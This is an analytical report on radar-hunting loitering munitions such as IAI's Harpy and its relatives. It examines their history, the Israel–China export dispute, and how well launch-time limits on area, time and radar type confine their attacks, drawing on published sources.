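# Radar-hunting loitering munitions and how well limits on area, time and target type work

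## What radar-hunting loitering munitions are and how they are limited

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can circle and search before it attacks. The radar-hunting kind carries an anti-radiation seeker, a passive receiver that detects radar transmissions and steers the weapon towards their source. The best-known example is the Harpy, a delta-winged aircraft of about 135 kilograms made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Before launch, a Harpy crew sets where the weapon searches, for how long, and which radar signals count as targets. The crew does not know then which radar the weapon will hit, if any, and nobody approves the attack after launch. Armed forces have owned such weapons for more than thirty years, so there is a patchy record for judging whether limits set in advance can keep an attack to the targets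 planners intended.

### Why air-defence radars are hard to attack

An air-defence radar must transmit to find aircraft and guide missiles towards them, and the transmission gives away its position. Anti-radiation missiles, such as the American HARM (High-Speed Antiradiation Missile), home in on this signal. Radar crews can counter them by moving the radar or keeping transmissions short. Many radars are mounted on vehicles, so one photographed by a reconnaissance aircraft in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. If a radar stops transmitting while a missile is on its way, the missile loses the signal it was following. In a statement from IAI (2019), Boaz Levy, then head of the company's missiles and space group, described targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time.

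The HARM missile's speed gives it only a limited advantage. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* points out that a HARM's speed, range and direction of approach are predictable, so defenders can plan for them. Air Force Magazine (1987) considered it an open question whether American F-4G aircraft with HARMs could still intimidate Soviet surface-to-air missile crews.

Suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) means destroying or silencing the radars and missiles that threaten aircraft. Intimidation is often enough, because a radar that its crew dare not switch on cannot guide a missile at a passing aircraft. A single anti-radar missile may keep a radar off for a few minutes, but a weapon that stays overhead could keep it off for hours, even if it never hits anything. Longer flight time could also let the weapon deal with sites that nobody had found beforehand, as Brookings'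 *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* points out.

The idea is older than the Harpy. Gettinger (2023), in *One way attack*, traces it to AXILLARY, a project that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in early 1973. Cheap drones full of explosive would circle until a radar began to search for aircraft, and then dive into it. The designers left out remote piloting to save cost and complexity. "We don't want a man in the loop," Brigadier General Lovic Hodnette of the US Air Force told Congress in March 1975, citing manpower and logistics. The lack of an operator later became the main point of contention about these weapons.

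Neither AXILLARY nor the programmes that followed it produced a weapon that entered US service. *Boeing CQM/CGM-121 Pave Tiger/Seek Spinner* describes one late attempt, a weapon that flew in tests between 1987 and 1989 and could loiter over a designated area until it detected a radar. The programme ended in 1989.

In the 1982 Lebanon war, Israeli forces did very well against air defences by combining anti-radiation missiles with decoy drones, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) traces the Harpy to that experience. Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, which draws on company officials, gives the narrower explanation that IAI already made missiles that needed no guidance after launch, but the people firing them were not always certain where the targets were. In the late 1980s the South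 African arms firm Kentron sold IAI the plans for a loitering drone called the ARD-10. IAI developed the Harpy from them and first tested it in 1989. Gettinger thinks the American projects probably contributed too.

These accounts are broadly consistent, but *HARPY* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, claims more than 40 years of operational experience in the field. That would put the weapon in use by 1985, four years before its first test. Much of the public knowledge of the Harpy comes from such brochures, which should be read as advertising.

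### One Harpy mission

Defense Update gives the fullest public outline of how a mission runs. A Harpy battery has three trucks with 18 launch canisters each, a ground control station and a support unit. The crew plan the mission in the control station, either on its own or together with other aircraft missions. They program and test each weapon, then check its seeker against a radar simulator just before launch.

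A rocket booster pushes the Harpy out of its canister, and the aircraft then flies itself along a set of waypoints to its patrol area. The Harpy's top speed is about 185 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than an hour to reach a patrol area 200 kilometres away. It then circles there for hours while its seeker searches along and across its flight path.

When the seeker picks up a radar, the onboard computer compares the signal with the emitter library, a stored list describing the radar signals that count as targets, and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives almost vertically and homes in on the transmission. The fuze sets off the warhead just above the target, where the blast does most harm to the antenna and the equipment around it. If the radar crew switch off the radar during the dive, the weapon can break off and go back to circling. If it finds no radar, it destroys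 itself over an area its operators designated.

A full battery can put up to 54 Harpys over a target area at once. Each flies its own programmed mission, so the crew has to get the settings right for every one, with no later step for catching an error.

### The three limits

The crew controls the mission only through three limits. The area limit is the geographic zone, set before launch, in which the weapon is meant to search and attack. The time limit is the period, set by programming or by fuel, during which it can attack. The target-class limit restricts attacks to one kind of object, here radars whose signals match the emitter library. A commander who launches a Harpy under these limits gives launch-time authorisation, a human decision to permit attacks within set limits without further approval of each target. The alternative is an operator-approved attack, which a person confirms over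 a data link after seeing the target.

An ordinary homing missile is also limited in area, time and target type. It flies in one direction for a short time, and its seeker responds to certain signals. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish it from a loitering munition by what the person launching it knows. The pilot who fires a homing missile has already chosen a target, or a particular group of targets, and fires within limits tight enough that only those will be in the seeker's field of view when it turns on. Whoever launches a loitering munition knows the class of target and the broad area, but not which specific target the weapon will engage. IAI markets the Harpy as needing no "prior intelligence on the target's location".

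The limits on area, time and target type must exclude every radar in the zone that the planners would not want to hit, including radars they don't know about, for as long as the weapon is flying. Doubling both the area and the flight time roughly quadruples the opportunity for an unforeseen transmitter to come on the air. A very selective target library could make that harmless, but with a loose one, avoiding unwanted strikes would depend on the area and time limits.

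The Harpy's seeker receives a signal, and its computer checks whether the signal matches an entry in its library. This does not establish whose radar it is or what stands next to it, so planners have to infer both before launch from what they know of the area. Defense Update's statement that the Harpy attacks any "hostile" radar that comes on in its vicinity therefore overstates what the weapon can distinguish. A matching signal from something other than an intended target is a false match, and a false match inside the area during the permitted time meets every condition for an attack.

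The Harpy's endurance also affects how out of date the planners' information can become before it strikes. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), which covers 24 loitering munitions, lists the Harpy's endurance as nine hours, based on IAI's own figures. The Harpy could therefore strike several hours after the decision to launch it. Governments and researchers disagree about whether these characteristics make it an "autonomous weapon", but the three limits can be examined without settling that question.

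### Harpy, Harpy NG, Harop and Mini Harpy

IAI makes several weapons with similar names and, in some cases, the same airframe. Writers often confuse them, which matters because the weapons differ in whether a person approves the attack.

| Weapon | Seeker | Who decides on the attack | Stated endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar | The crew, at launch | 9 hours (Watts and Bode) |
| Harpy NG | Radar, with a wider frequency range | The crew, at launch; SIPRI also reports an operator mode | About 6 hours (Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016)) or 9 hours (SIPRI) |
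| Harop | Day and infrared camera; radar homing in dispute | An operator, over a data link | 9 hours (IAI's *HAROP* (2025)) |
| Mini Harpy | Radar and camera | An operator, or by some accounts the crew at launch when it homes on a radar | 1 hour (IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025)) |

The Harpy NG ("new generation") appeared at the Singapore Airshow in 2016. IAI said then that it had extended the seeker's coverage to much lower frequencies and put the seeker in the Harop's airframe, which flies higher and for longer. Defense Update says the frequencies changed because modern target-acquisition and fire-control radars had moved to lower bands. Like its predecessor, the NG automatically engages transmitters in its assigned area. The wider band lets the user put more kinds of radar in the target library, and the longer flight gives the weapon more time to encounter one.

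The Mini Harpy, which IAI announced in 2019, carries both a radar seeker and a camera. Levy said that it would wait in the air for the target to appear and destroy it within seconds, and in the same statement IAI promised operators control up to the last moment. Watts and Bode cite reports that explain how both could be true. The weapon can reportedly use its radar seeker to attack a transmitting target fully autonomously, while an operator uses the camera to guide it to a silent one. In another report they cite, the radar seeker points the camera at the source so that the operator can look before approving the attack. The same aircraft can therefore attack under authorisation given at launch or with an operator's approval during flight, and a bystander watching it dive could not tell which. Its time limit is much tighter than the Harpy's. IAI gave a mission duration of two hours in 2019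 and gives one hour now.

The Harop is the hardest to classify as a radar-hunting weapon. IAI has for years consistently described it as a camera-guided weapon whose operator selects the target. Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* reported that a satellite data link lets the operator select the target at any time during the flight. An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace that the big difference from the Harpy was that an electro-optical seeker replaced the radiation seeker and a human operator was added to the attack. IAI's October 2025 brochure lists a camera and infrared seeker, an operator in the loop and the ability to abort, but no radar seeker.

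Sources disagree on whether the Harop can find and attack targets without a human operator. SIPRI counts it among four operational systems that could find, track and attack targets with no human involvement after launch, but adds that this mode seems to be reserved for suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), where the Harop would behave much like an anti-radiation missile. Airforce Technology's *HAROP* lists an "anti-radar homing system" alongside its cameras. Watts and Bode quote several analysts who say that it homes on radars by itself, and they classify it as an anti-radiation system, although their own entry for its sensors lists only cameras. By contrast, Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that, after extensive research, they could find only one operational weapon that chose its own targets in this way, the Harpy.

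IAI's account of the standard Harop looks more likely than SIPRI's, which gives it a second, radar-seeking mode. IAI has a motive to stress the operator's role, since it sells the Harop partly on avoiding collateral damage. But it also advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous", and it is hard to see why it would advertise a radar seeker in one product and hide it in the other. For the second mode, SIPRI cites defence news sites and the reference site GlobalSecurity, but no test report or manual. The mistake could easily have arisen, or at least spread, because the Harpy NG is a radar seeker in a Harop airframe and some writers call the Harop the "Harpy 2". A special version with a radar seeker for some customer remains possible.

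If that is right, a Harop strike in combat is probably an operator-approved attack, and it provides very little evidence of how well limits set at launch would have worked alone. The Harop's combat record is far better known than the Harpy's, so much of the evidence people cite about "Harpy-type" weapons may concern operator approval rather than limits set at launch.

### Buyers, imitators and the dispute over China

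Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy besides Israel, and Defense Update adds Chile. Levy said in 2019 that combined sales of the Harpy and Harop were in the thousands.

Taiwan's state weapons institute, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, first showed its own radar-hunting drone, the Chien Hsiang, in 2017. Watts and Bode record a range of 1,000 kilometres, an endurance of five hours and a plan to deliver 104 by 2025. One commentator they cite calls it a near-copy of the Harpy, but institute officials say the resemblance is coincidental. Like the Harpy, it reportedly breaks off its attack and resumes circling when the radar stops transmitting. It also has both a radar seeker and cameras, which appears to conflict with IAI's claim that the Mini Harpy is the only loitering munition with both.

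Taiwan's interest is understandable because China had Harpys first. Shichor (2005) recounts the history in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*. Israel negotiated the sale in the mid-1990s and told the United States, which was upset but did not explicitly object. By 1999 China had reportedly bought about a hundred for $55–70 million. In July 2002 the *Washington Times* reported that several had appeared in a Chinese exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of spare parts, and Harpy components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December American officials believed the work went beyond spares and overhaul and amounted to an upgrade.

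American officials most feared the addition of sensors to China's Harpy drones that might detect radar sites even when their crews had turned them off, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. Washington demanded that Israel stop the work and confiscate the Chinese-owned parts. Israel replied that the Harpy contained no American technology and that the original contract covered the work. The United States reportedly suspended cooperation with Israel on the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, and Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported a settlement under which China would get no upgrades. On 16 August 2005 the two defence ministries announced an understanding on technology security; the text is in the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005). Officials on both sides described it as a duty to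 consult, and the Pentagon's spokesman said it gave Washington no veto.

Reports differ on what became of the parts. Arms Control Today, citing the newspaper *Haaretz*, reported that Israel was expected to keep them and pay compensation. DIMSE's *The Harpy*, an entry in a database of Israeli arms exports, says Israel returned the Harpys without the upgrade. The difference mattered little to China's arsenal, since Shichor noted at the time that China still held most, if not all, of its drones.

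Throughout the dispute, the governments argued about hardware. The published accounts mention no condition on where China might send its Harpys, how long they might search or which radars their libraries might contain, and it is difficult to see how Israel could have enforced one. A Harpy crew programs the weapon in its own control station shortly before launch, so once the batteries were in Fujian, China decided the area, hours and targets. A US congressional commission had warned in 2004 that the drones threatened command-and-control facilities on Taiwan and American forces in the region. Even limits that worked perfectly might therefore confine the attacks to American and Taiwanese radars.

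A supplier keeps some control over target types because it sets the outer limit on what the seeker can detect. A crew cannot program a seeker to find a silent radar if the seeker cannot detect one, which is why allies quarrelled over the proposed sensors. The supplier keeps this control only while the buyer depends on it to make the weapon. Shichor expected in 2005 that China would soon develop its own lethal drones, and DIMSE's entry cites a later report of a Chinese loitering munition of the Harpy type.

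## What the design shows about area and time limits

Only the waypoints that the crew loads before launch define a Harpy's search area, so the area limit can be no more accurate than the aircraft's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by 5 kilometres, the whole search pattern shifts by 5 kilometres, and the onboard systems may not detect a fault.

### How the weapon stays in its area

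Uncrewed aircraft generally combine satellite and inertial navigation. A satellite receiver, using GPS or a similar system, gives a position to within metres. An inertial system estimates position by starting from a known point and adding up the accelerations and turns its sensors measure. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but each small measuring error carries over into all later estimates. Regular satellite fixes keep these errors from building up.

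Satellite navigation signals are very weak on arrival, so a defender can jam them with a modest transmitter. *Stochastic High Fidelity Simulation and Scenarios for Testing* (2021) explains that a small fixed-wing aircraft then falls back on dead reckoning and drifts slowly but steadily off its route. It keeps flying the pattern its crew programmed, but over different ground. Counterfeit satellite signals could be worse than jamming because a defender could use them to push the aircraft in a chosen direction.

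IAI does not publish what navigation equipment the Harpy carries. It claims "immunity to GNSS jamming" for the Harop, meaning jamming of satellite navigation. Another firm, Palladyne Aerospace & Defense, advertises IAI's Harpy for missions in "GNSS-denied" battlefields. Neither company explains how the weapons would navigate in these conditions. They might use an antenna that rejects signals from the jammer's direction, which would maintain satellite fixes and keep the area limit accurate. They might also use a good inertial unit, but this would only slow the drift in the weapon's position estimate. Matching camera images to a stored map could remove the drift altogether, but the standard Harpy has no camera.

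"Immunity" may also mean only that the weapon continues its mission. Buyers want that, and a seeker can home on a radar without a satellite signal. But a weapon that keeps searching with a bad position estimate is more likely to break the area limit than one that stops searching.

### Nine hours of drift

The textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology* gives one nautical mile an hour as a typical drift rate for inertial systems of the kind that commercial aircraft carry. Suppose a Harpy has such a system, its crew assigns it a square box 20 kilometres on a side, and jamming denies it satellite fixes for nine hours. It would drift nine nautical miles, or about 17 kilometres. The table shows how much of the flown pattern stays inside the box if the drift is at right angles to one side.

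| Hours without a satellite fix | Drift | Share of the pattern still inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 km | 91% |
| 3 | 5.6 km | 72% |
| 6 | 11.1 km | 44% |
| 9 | 16.7 km | 17% |

The centre of the pattern crosses the edge of the box after about five and a half hours. By the end, five-sixths of the ground under the weapon is outside the area it was authorised to search.

This illustration doesn't directly describe the real Harpy. One nautical mile an hour is an average for a class of equipment, and actual errors don't grow at a constant rate. Jammers also have limited range, so a weapon might get good position fixes for the first hour or two and start drifting only near the target.

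However, airliner-quality navigation is a lot to expect of an aircraft that destroys itself. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) classes the inertial sensors in drones and guided weapons as "tactical" grade, which can navigate alone for only a few minutes. An aircraft with such a unit would have to rely on its airspeed and compass. If its wind estimate were wrong by 10 kilometres an hour, it would be 10 kilometres from its calculated position after one hour. The Harpy may well carry something better, since China reportedly paid more than half a million dollars for each one. But without a good unit or some other aid, 17 kilometres is an optimistic estimate of the error after nine hours of jamming.

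Planners can allow for drift by making the permitted area larger than the flight pattern. If a 20-kilometre pattern could drift 17 kilometres in any direction, the area would have to be about 53 kilometres wide, and planners would have to make sure that seven times as much ground was free of unwanted radars. Shortening the flight is easier, because two hours of drift at the same rate comes to less than 4 kilometres.

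### The area the seeker covers

Even with perfect navigation, the waypoints fix only where the weapon flies. Its seeker can receive signals from much farther away. Radar signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth sets the outer limit. For a receiver at height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*). The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With *h* in metres and the distance *d* in kilometres, the formula becomes:

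*d* ≈ 4.12√*h*

A weapon at 3,000 metres can therefore in principle receive signals from a transmitter on the ground up to about 226 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers some 160,000 square kilometres, 400 times the area of the 20-kilometre box. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* gives the Harpy NG's altitude as 15,000 feet, or about 4,570 metres, where the horizon is 279 kilometres away. Flying lower would hardly solve the problem, because the weapon would have to fly 6 metres above the ground to bring the horizon in to 10 kilometres.

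The seeker can't detect a radar beyond the horizon, and its real range is probably shorter because hills block signals, the seeker needs a certain signal strength, and a radar sends most of its power in a narrow beam that may point elsewhere. But the seeker picks up the radar's transmission after a one-way trip, while the radar depends on a faint echo that has travelled out and back. A good receiver can therefore often detect a radar from beyond the distance at which the radar could detect the aircraft carrying the receiver.

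Receiving a radar's signal does no harm by itself. Ynetnews gives the Harpy NG's average speed as 120 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a radar at the 226-kilometre horizon is almost two hours away, and the weapon would have to leave its patrol area to reach it. The area limit therefore depends heavily on how the software responds to a matching signal from outside that area.

### From a bearing to a position

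A passive seeker first measures a direction. Unlike a radar, it has no echo to time, so one reading does not give the distance. Signal strength does not settle the distance either, because a strong signal may come from a weak radar nearby or a powerful one far away. The weapon's computer would need to estimate where a distant radar was before it could test whether the radar lay inside the box.

The usual way to locate a transmitter is to take bearings from several points along the flight path. Koks (2007) reviews the mathematics in *Numerical Calculations for Passive Geolocation Scenarios*, written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Lines drawn along two exact bearings would cross at the transmitter. Real bearings contain errors, so the lines from many readings slightly miss a common point, and an algorithm estimates the position that fits them best. Some algorithms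 process all the readings together, and others update the estimate with each new one.

Suppose a Harpy is flying north and its seeker finds a radar due east. After 10 kilometres, the bearing has shifted 11.3 degrees towards the rear, which puts the radar 50 kilometres away. If the measured shift is wrong by one degree, the estimate becomes 46 or 55 kilometres. An error of up to five degrees could put it anywhere from 34 to 91 kilometres.

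Errors of this size are realistic. Koks gives a typical accuracy of 10 to 15 degrees for a system that compares signal strength at four antennas, and 2 degrees with eight. Comparing the phase of the wave at separate antennas can be accurate to better than half a degree, but may need more room than a small aircraft has. More readings help if the bearing keeps changing, but it barely changes for a homing weapon because the weapon flies straight at the radar.

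Koks also points out that an error in the receiver's own position limits how accurately it can locate the transmitter. Satellite and inertial navigation together normally keep that error small, but when satellite signals are jammed, drift in the weapon's estimate of its own position carries over directly into the calculated position of the target.

Estimating the distance to a radar is harder when the radar transmits only briefly. In ten seconds at 120 kilometres an hour, an aircraft moves about 330 metres, so the bearing to a radar 50 kilometres away changes by at most 0.4 degrees. Most of the equipment Koks describes can't get a useful distance from such a small change.

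An aircraft can estimate its distance from a radar, even from a single pulse, by combining its own height with the angle below the horizontal at which the signal arrives. Khalaf-Allah (2021), in *Emitter Location with Azimuth and Elevation Measurements Using a Single Aerial Platform*, tested several versions of this method in simulation and got acceptable accuracy from those that combined many measurements. The method is very sensitive to error at long range. From a height of 3,000 metres, a radar 50 kilometres away is only 3.4 degrees below the horizontal, and a one-degree error changes the estimated distance to 39 or 71 kilometres. At 5 kilometres, the same error changes the estimate by only about 200 metres.

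It would therefore make sense to leave the check until late in the approach. The Harpy's final dive is nearly vertical, so when it begins, the weapon is almost directly above the radar and its own position is a close estimate of the radar's. A rule against diving outside the box would need no triangulation, only the navigation system that already steers the weapon between waypoints. The rule would still be affected by drift, but it would prevent attacks on radars far outside the area when navigation was working.

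No public source cited here shows that the Harpy has such a rule, or any other check of the target's position against the box. In Defense Update's two accounts, the original Harpy attacks radars "in its vicinity", which could extend well past the waypoints, while the Harpy NG has an assigned "area of responsibility", which sounds more like a boundary. Neither phrase is strong evidence. Watts and Bode mention no position test either, though they warn that public information on such weapons has gaps and that their entries are indicative.

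Published descriptions of the Harpy indicate that there is a limit on the area it patrols, but not whether the same limit applies to what it attacks. A manufacturer has little reason to publish its targeting logic, so the omission is weak evidence that attacks have no such limit. But nobody outside the governments and companies concerned can assume that they do.

### Fuel, clocks and old information

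The time limit is technically easier to enforce than the area limit. A clock needs no outside signal, so jamming does not affect it, and a cheap one will lose very little time in nine hours. If the software forbids attacks after a set time, the rule will hold even when the weapon is outside its permitted area.

The evidence that the Harpy has such a cut-off is weak. Defense Update writes that crews can launch it for continuous operations or for "time limited strike packages", which suggests some control over timing. A Harpy that finds no radar destroys itself, which also implies a programmed end to the mission, but low fuel could trigger that end as easily as a time limit could.

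Fuel alone is a poor limit. How long it lasts depends on height, speed and weather, and a weapon that runs out of fuel comes down wherever it happens to be. The published endurance figures are also unsuitable for setting a limit. IAI's web page for the Mini Harpy gives "at least 80 minutes", which is the minimum a buyer wants to know, but someone relying on fuel to end the danger needs to know the maximum.

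The time limit also caps the age of the commander's information. If the last survey of transmitters in the area was three hours old at launch and the weapon strikes eight hours later, the attack relies on information that is eleven hours old. A truck-mounted radar travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross the 20-kilometre box in 24 minutes. A friendly unit could arrive, set up and start transmitting long after the survey, possibly with the weapon already overhead.

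A data link could help if it let the crew cancel the mission or change the area. Watts and Bode cite reports that IAI developed one for the Harpy so that people could designate targets remotely. They do not describe it as a way to recall the weapon, and IAI still sells the Harpy as "fire and forget". Without a working link, the only way to keep the commander's information from going out of date is to set a short time limit at launch, but that removes much of the reason to buy a loitering weapon.

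### The published endurance and range figures

The figures for this family of weapons differ enough between sources to change the arithmetic above. The table separates IAI's own numbers from those of other outlets. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports one set of IAI's numbers, and the other outlets include the trade site Autonomy Global, which published *IAI’s Advanced HAROP Loitering Munition Gets Stealth Upgrade and Naval Integration*.

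| Weapon | Endurance | Range | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 hours | 200 km | IAI, as cited by Watts and Bode |
| Harpy NG | About 6 hours' loitering | Not given | Defense Update |
| Harpy NG | About 9 hours | Not given | Ynetnews |
| Harop | 9 hours | Not given | IAI |
| Harop | Up to 6 hours | 1,000 km | Airforce Technology |
| Harop, upgraded | Up to 9 hours | 200 km | Autonomy Global |
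| Mini Harpy | 2 hours | 100 km | IAI in 2019, as reported by Janes |
| Mini Harpy | At least 80 minutes | 100 km | IAI's web page |
| Mini Harpy | 1 hour | 100 km | IAI's 2025 brochure |
| Chien Hsiang | 5 hours | 1,000 km | Taiwanese press, as cited by Watts and Bode |

The nine-hour endurance given for the original Harpy is doubtful. Ynetnews reports that the Harpy NG's nine-hour endurance was 40 per cent longer than the previous model's, which would give the older weapon about six and a half hours. IAI's October 2025 brochure, titled *HARPY*, advertises "longer range and extended loitering capability" but gives no figures. Those improvements match the NG's, so IAI may now be using the old name for the newer aircraft. If so, the nine hours that Watts and Bode took from IAI probably describe the NG, and an older Harpy in a foreign arsenal has a shorter maximum flight time.

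Defense Update's figure of six hours for the NG may exclude the journey to the target area. But a 200-kilometre journey at Ynetnews's average speed takes about an hour and 40 minutes, which would explain only part of the difference between six and nine hours. Nine hours is the safer assumption for a planner who wants to know when the danger ends.

The range figures probably measure different things. An aircraft that averages 120 kilometres an hour for nine hours covers 1,080 kilometres, so the Harpy is very unlikely to run out of fuel at its 200-kilometre range. That figure is more likely the distance from the launcher at which the weapon can still spend useful time searching. The 1,000 kilometres that Airforce Technology gives for the Harop looks like the total distance flown. A weapon that goes astray could therefore have enough fuel to fly several times as far as IAI's range figure.

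IAI's own figures for the Mini Harpy differ by 20 minutes between a current web page and a 2025 brochure, a gap equal to a third of the shorter figure. A commander would need the value for the version in the launcher, measured with full fuel or battery and in favourable weather.

### What happens when time runs out

The published accounts agree that a Harpy that finds no target is destroyed at the end of its mission, but they differ on how. Defense Update reports that it self-destructs over a designated area. Ynetnews, writing about the Harpy NG when IAI unveiled it, reports that the weapon steers itself to a secondary target or crashes in a predetermined area. Watts and Bode repeat the Ynetnews version but cite no other source for it, so it remains a single report.

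Disposal in a preset area is the best supported of these. Two outlets independently describe it for different versions of the weapon, and an aircraft with a warhead of about 15 kilograms obviously needs some such arrangement. It is less clear whether the warhead explodes at the end. Defense Update describes the weapon as self-destructing, which implies that it does, but an aircraft that merely crashes might leave live explosive on the ground.

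The NG could plausibly attack a secondary target, since according to Ynetnews it can store several attack scenarios. The report does not make clear what a secondary target is. If it is another radar, the weapon needs a signal to home on, and the attack resembles the primary one. If it is a fixed place such as a building, the radar seeker can't guide the dive, and the weapon must rely on stored coordinates. In the worked case, after nine hours of jamming, it would come down about 17 kilometres from the target.

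The same error affects the disposal area. Planners may choose an empty stretch of desert or sea, but a weapon that has drifted will destroy itself somewhere else. The weapon also needs enough fuel left to reach the disposal area, and none of the published accounts explains what happens if the engine fails or a headwind uses up the fuel.

The evidence is weakest for a return to base. IAI's brochures mention no landing gear, parachute or other means of recovery for the Harpy. Airforce Technology reports that a Harop "returns" to loitering, not to base, after an operator aborts its attack. It then still carries its warhead and has less fuel than before.

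## What the design shows about limiting targets by radar signature

The reliability of the target-class limit depends on how accurately the seeker matches received signals to its emitter library. IAI publishes neither the library's contents nor the seeker's error rate, so the best guide to how matching works is open research on radar receivers in general.

### How a receiver describes a radar

Most radars send short pulses and listen for echoes in between. For each pulse, a receiver records a few measurements, together called a pulse description word. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones: time of arrival, direction of arrival, carrier frequency, pulse width (how long the pulse lasts) and amplitude (how strong it is).

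Other features can be measured only over a run of pulses. The pulse repetition interval is the time between the arrival of one pulse and the next. Changes in amplitude show the scan pattern. As a rotating antenna's beam sweeps past the receiver, the pulses get stronger and then weaker, and the time between successive peaks is the rotation period.

Many of these features follow from the radar's job. An echo from an aircraft 150 kilometres away comes back after one millisecond, so a radar that searches to that distance usually leaves at least a millisecond between pulses. An air force and a civil aviation authority that both want to watch aircraft at 150 kilometres will tend to buy radars with similar intervals, which limits how distinctive a signature can be.

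A brief transmission also gives the receiver little to measure. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every millisecond, turns once every six seconds and has a beam 1.5 degrees wide. In each turn, the beam points at the receiver for 25 milliseconds, long enough for 25 pulses, and then moves away for almost six seconds. A sensitive receiver may pick up weaker energy that leaks out in other directions. If it doesn't, a radar that transmits for only five seconds gives it at most one burst, which is too little to measure the rotation period.

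### Separating overlapping signals

A seeker can receive signals from radars far outside its search area, and their pulses arrive mixed together. The receiver has to sort the pulses into one train per radar, a step called deinterleaving, before it can compare anything with the library.

Direction helps separate the radars, because pulses from different bearings must come from different places. The repetition interval can then separate radars on the same bearing. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700. The gaps between neighbouring pulses in the mixed stream are irregular. But if the software measures the gap between every pair of pulses and counts how often each value occurs, 700 and 1,000 stand out, along with their multiples. It can then pick out the pulses that fit each interval.

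Qu and colleagues report that this method typically fails once a radar's pulse interval varies by more than 10 to 15 per cent, and many modern radars vary it on purpose. Newer software groups pulses by several features at once or uses a neural network. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, tested one such network on synthetic recordings with up to 110 transmitters each. A typical stretch of 256 pulses came from about nine transmitters. Their best version scored 0.58, where 1 means perfect sorting. They used synthetic data because governments classify real intercepts, and this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well a Harpy sorts its signals.

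Poor sorting can cause a false match. If two radars on one bearing each send a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, and the pulses alternate evenly, they look like a single radar with an interval of 500 microseconds. The receiver could then report a radar that does not exist. No two radars send pulses at exactly the same rate, so the pattern would soon break up, but a weapon built to react within seconds may act before it does.

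### Matching and ranking

A library entry needs a range for each feature, because measurements contain errors and radars vary. A made-up entry might list a frequency of 3.00 to 3.10 gigahertz, a pulse width of 5 to 7 microseconds, an interval of 990 to 1,010 microseconds and a rotation period of about six seconds. The computer would reject an airport radar at 2.80 gigahertz even if its other features matched. But if the target radar can hop between frequencies, whoever writes the library might widen the frequency range to 2.70 to 3.10 gigahertz. The airport radar would then fall within that range, and only the other features could rule it out.

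Wide ranges therefore cause false matches, while narrow ones make the weapon miss its targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) worked through this trade-off in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, for a munition that compares images of objects on the ground with a stored template. In their example, it searches an area with one real target and, on average, 25 false ones. At the setting that gives the best chance of hitting the real target, the sensor mistakes a false target for a real one only about 2.5 per cent of the time, but there are so many false targets that the munition still attacks one on 32 per cent of missions.

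A stricter setting in the same example cuts false attacks to 20 per cent of missions but also lowers the chance of hitting the real target from 53.5 to 48.3 per cent. Many commanders would accept that trade-off. IAI does not disclose whether a Harpy crew can adjust the equivalent setting.

Once the seeker acquires a signal, the Harpy's computer also ranks the threat, but no public account explains how. It might plausibly rank radars that guide missiles above radars that only search for aircraft. Such a ranking would reflect how much the attacker wants to hit each radar, not how certain the match is, so a doubtful match with an important radar could outrank a clear match with a minor one.

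According to Defense Update, the weapon dives only "if the target is verified". The standard Harpy has no second sensor, so verification probably means the seeker measures the signal again. A second measurement would catch a random measuring error but not a bad library entry, since both measurements would be compared with the same entry.

### Why the weapon breaks off when a radar goes silent

The seeker relies on the radar's signal both to recognise the target and to steer towards it. If the crew switch the radar off, a Harpy has no bearing to follow and no camera to find the antenna. It could continue towards the radar's last estimated position, but it would probably miss if the estimate was poor or the radar had driven away. Unlike a fast missile, a slow propeller aircraft with fuel left can pull out of its dive and resume the search, which saves the weapon and keeps the radar crew under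 threat.

Breaking off does little to prevent mistakes, however, and mostly protects the people the weapon is meant to attack. The weapon breaks off when it loses the radar signal, whether or not it was attacking the right target. Missile crews who know about Harpys will switch off their radar when they suspect one is near, but controllers at a civilian airport will probably leave theirs on, because aircraft depend on it and they have no reason to expect an attack.

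It is also unclear whether the computer restarts the comparison when the signal returns or uses the earlier match, which would let the munition dive sooner. Restarting would be safer, but it would give a blinking radar more time to disappear.

### What a match establishes

A match means that the seeker received a transmission whose measured features fit a library entry. If the entry and the measurements are good, the source is probably a radar of the listed type or something that imitates one. Planners must still infer who owns the radar and what is around it, even though IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) advertises that the weapon identifies "enemy radar targets".

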